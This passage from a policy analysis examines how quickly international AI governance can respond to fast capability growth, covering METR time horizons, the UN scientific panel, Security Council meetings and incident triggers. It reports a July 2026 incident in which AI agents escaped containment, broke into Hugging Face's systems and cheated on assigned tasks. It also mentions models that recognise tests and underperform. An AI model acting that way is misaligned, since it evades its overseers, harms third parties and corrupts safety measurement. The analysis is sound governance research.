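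Other recent estimates are close to the faster rate. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tasks, found 4.8 months, give or take about a month. The two estimates differ much more on the time horizons themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the month of the New Delhi summit, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and 38 hours on WeirdML's.

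### What the measure leaves out

Starting from 12 hours, the panel's range would give a time horizon of 59 to 195 hours by the Geneva summit, or roughly one and a half to five working weeks. But nobody could confirm this with METR's current tasks. In May 2026 METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher declined to take the 12-hour figure literally for similar reasons.

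The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, a computer can score them, and they need little background knowledge. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can be trusted with two-hour jobs.

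Some of the trend's smoothness may come from the method. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, with a curve of this shape, a new model that solves even one more long task will almost automatically continue the doubling. The exact rate may therefore be unreliable, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built differently and combines about 40 tests, also shows a speed-up. It rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. At those rates, the index gained about 4 or 5 points between Bletchley Park and Seoul and would gain about 20 between New Delhi and Geneva.

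Neither measure shows how dangerous a system is, how many people use it or whether it follows instructions. A doubling also doesn't always make an agreement obsolete. The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework is as clear now as it was in 2024, but a limit tied to a particular test score can become useless within a year. Governments that can't meet more often could still make their agreements last longer if they fixed who must report what and left the technical thresholds to a body that can revise them.

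### Which forums took up the July 2026 break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next AI summit was about eleven months away and the next session of the UN Dialogue about ten, but two UN bodies discussed the incident much sooner.

On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel published its first thematic brief, a short report on the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported that three conditions researchers had long warned about had occurred together in a real system: a goal that people had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

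Two days later the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told it that agents had "escaped their individual containment to cheat on assigned tasks", according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted incidents reported rapidly (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

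The governments disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. France, which called the meeting as that month's Council president, urged countries to write common rules through the UN. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, as Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described the American position as a rejection of international controls. The United States and Russia can both veto Council resolutions, so the Council could discuss the problem quickly but was in no position to impose a solution.

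Even these faster responses depended on the calendar. The panel released its brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, and France scheduled the Council meeting for the same week, when ministers would already be there. This somewhat supports the idea that meetings make people finish things, but it also meant that the Council's high-level discussion came about two months after the break-in.

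The speed of the brief also had a drawback. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, questioned why the panel had chosen this case and argued that it treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined legal liability. They also criticised the panel's lack of openness. The panel did acknowledge that the immediate lesson was neglected cybersecurity, but it called the way developers train agents the graver concern. More time for outside comment might have improved the brief, but it would then have missed the meetings where it was most useful.

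### Reports, joint tests and briefs

Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser. The report came out in February 2026, and the previous full edition came out in January 2025. A year was too long to wait, so the team published two shorter updates in between, one in October 2025 on what AI systems could do and one in November on safeguards and risk management.

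Those updates reduced the longest wait from a year to between eight and nine months. However, if the team holds the next full edition until the Geneva summit, the wait will be about 16 months unless it publishes more updates before then.

The AI safety institutes have worked faster, at least at first. They ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, an average of four months apart. The first examined whether several institutes could test the same model and get comparable results. The second compared results across languages, and the third examined agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises mainly improved testing methods. They did not certify any system as safe, and the institutes couldn't have blocked one that failed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest,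 2024) explains that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers when they were set up.

Testing can be quick. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a new model's time horizon. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, according to Tanner and colleagues. Decisions about a particular model therefore take weeks, and no summit schedule could match that pace. But an international meeting can settle in advance which tests count and who sees the results.

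The UN panel is the newest of these channels. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and they released a first report on 1 July. They plan to publish thematic briefs before a full report in 2027. In July the panel listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures as likely subjects for the briefs, but it was free to start with the break-in instead. No government has to approve its findings, which removes one common source of delay.

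The panel's members need support to work at this pace, though. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that most of them had two or three panel meetings a week, and he asked governments to fund more meetings in person. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), also records his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, warning that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The panel also avoids recommending policies and is not allowed to cover military AI.

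### A crowded summer

Anyone who wants more meetings has to find room for them in the calendar. The list below draws on dates that Tanner and colleagues collected and covers less than six weeks of 2026.

| Dates | Meeting | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders' summit | Évian |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit | Washington |
| 6–7 July | First session of the UN Dialogue | Geneva |
| 6–10 July | World Summit on the Information Society Forum, on digital development | Geneva |
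| 7–10 July | AI for Good Global Summit, run by the UN's telecommunications agency | Geneva |
| 17–20 July | World AI Conference and a high-level meeting on AI governance | Shanghai |
| 23–25 July | APEC ministers' meeting on digital technology and AI, with related events | China |

These meetings lasted 23 days in total but took up only 17 calendar days, because the three in Geneva overlapped. On 7 July a government needed at least three people in the city to follow all of them. Large countries can send a separate team to each, but a small one may have a single diplomat who covers AI along with trade, health and human rights. Holding the events together saved on flights, but small delegations had to choose which ones to attend.

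The G7 and Pax Silica have limited membership, so no government was expected at every meeting. But small states have the least say over which meetings matter, so they can't safely skip many. Diplomats and experts at a February 2026 gathering asked for predictable consultation cycles and for formats that would let officials join from their capitals. They also warned strongly against duplicating existing forums (United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026)).

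The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. That estimate predates the UN Dialogue, which drew more than 170 countries, so far fewer must now be left out entirely. But a country can attend a two-day session without having staff who can assess a frontier model, and the panel notes that even most rich countries' governments lack the technical staff they need.

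The Dialogue may not last long enough to use all of the panel's work. Its one remaining session, in May 2027, will coincide with a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue's creation. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, it will stop meeting before the panel is halfway through its three-year term. The panel could still brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but those sessions are for questions and statements rather than negotiation.

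### More summits, technical meetings or emergency meetings?

If an incident is equally likely to happen at any time, the average wait for the next meeting is half the gap between meetings. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during that wait if it doubled every 4.6 months.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Growth in the time horizon during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| The present 16-month gap | 8 months | 3.4 times |
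| A summit every six months | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| A yearly summit, with a technical meeting halfway | 3 months for experts, 6 for leaders | 1.6 times, or 2.5 for leaders |
| An emergency meeting at two weeks' notice | 2 weeks | 1.1 times |

More frequent summits would shorten the wait, but governments would have to hold two or three a year to limit each gap to one doubling. If every host gave almost a year's notice, as Switzerland did, two or three governments would be preparing summits at once, probably without knowing what leaders would agree at the summit before theirs. Leaders already struggle to agree on a text once a year, and they are unlikely to do better every five months.

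Technical meetings between summits, which Velasco and colleagues also favour, are cheaper and suit the work better. The institutes' network already meets about twice a year, and its members can revise a test without approval from heads of government. But they can't commit their governments to anything expensive. China doesn't belong to the network, so the network would have no direct contact with Chinese authorities if a Chinese company's system caused an incident.

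Emergency meetings would be the fastest kind and the hardest to design. Governments would have to agree on what triggers a meeting, who decides that the trigger has occurred, and who must attend. Nobody currently has the right to summon a government to an AI summit. The Security Council can meet at short notice, but it leaves out most countries and is subject to vetoes.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose that developers release 40 major models a year and that each has a 5% chance of setting off the trigger by mistake. Governments should then expect two false alarms a year, with an 87% chance of at least one ($1-0.95^{40}$). After a few of these, ministers would start sending their deputies. A quick check by the institutes before anyone calls the ministers would help. If it caught 80% of the mistakes, there would be a false alarm about once every two and a half years. (The numbers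 are invented, but any automatic trigger would face the same problem.)

A trigger could be based on what a system can do or on what it has done. A capability trigger gives earlier warning, but governments promised in Seoul to work on such thresholds and had agreed on none by Paris. Capability measurements are also least reliable for the most capable systems, where they would matter most. METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the UN panel warns that models may recognise a test and perform below their ability.

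An incident trigger comes only after something has gone wrong, but it is much easier to apply. Nobody would have needed a benchmark to see that the July break-in qualified. Governments could also build on existing work. The OECD has a system for classifying AI incidents, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions, according to Tanner and colleagues. G7 leaders discussed sharing incident information at Évian, a month before the break-in. In September, the United States and China announced their own channel for communicating about AI incidents.

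The governments meeting in Geneva in June 2027 could adopt a shared definition, name a contact in each country and promise to hold a call within a set number of days. This agreement would not go out of date when the next model came out, and it would require less of governments than a limit on AI development. Governments could also easily test it with a drill.
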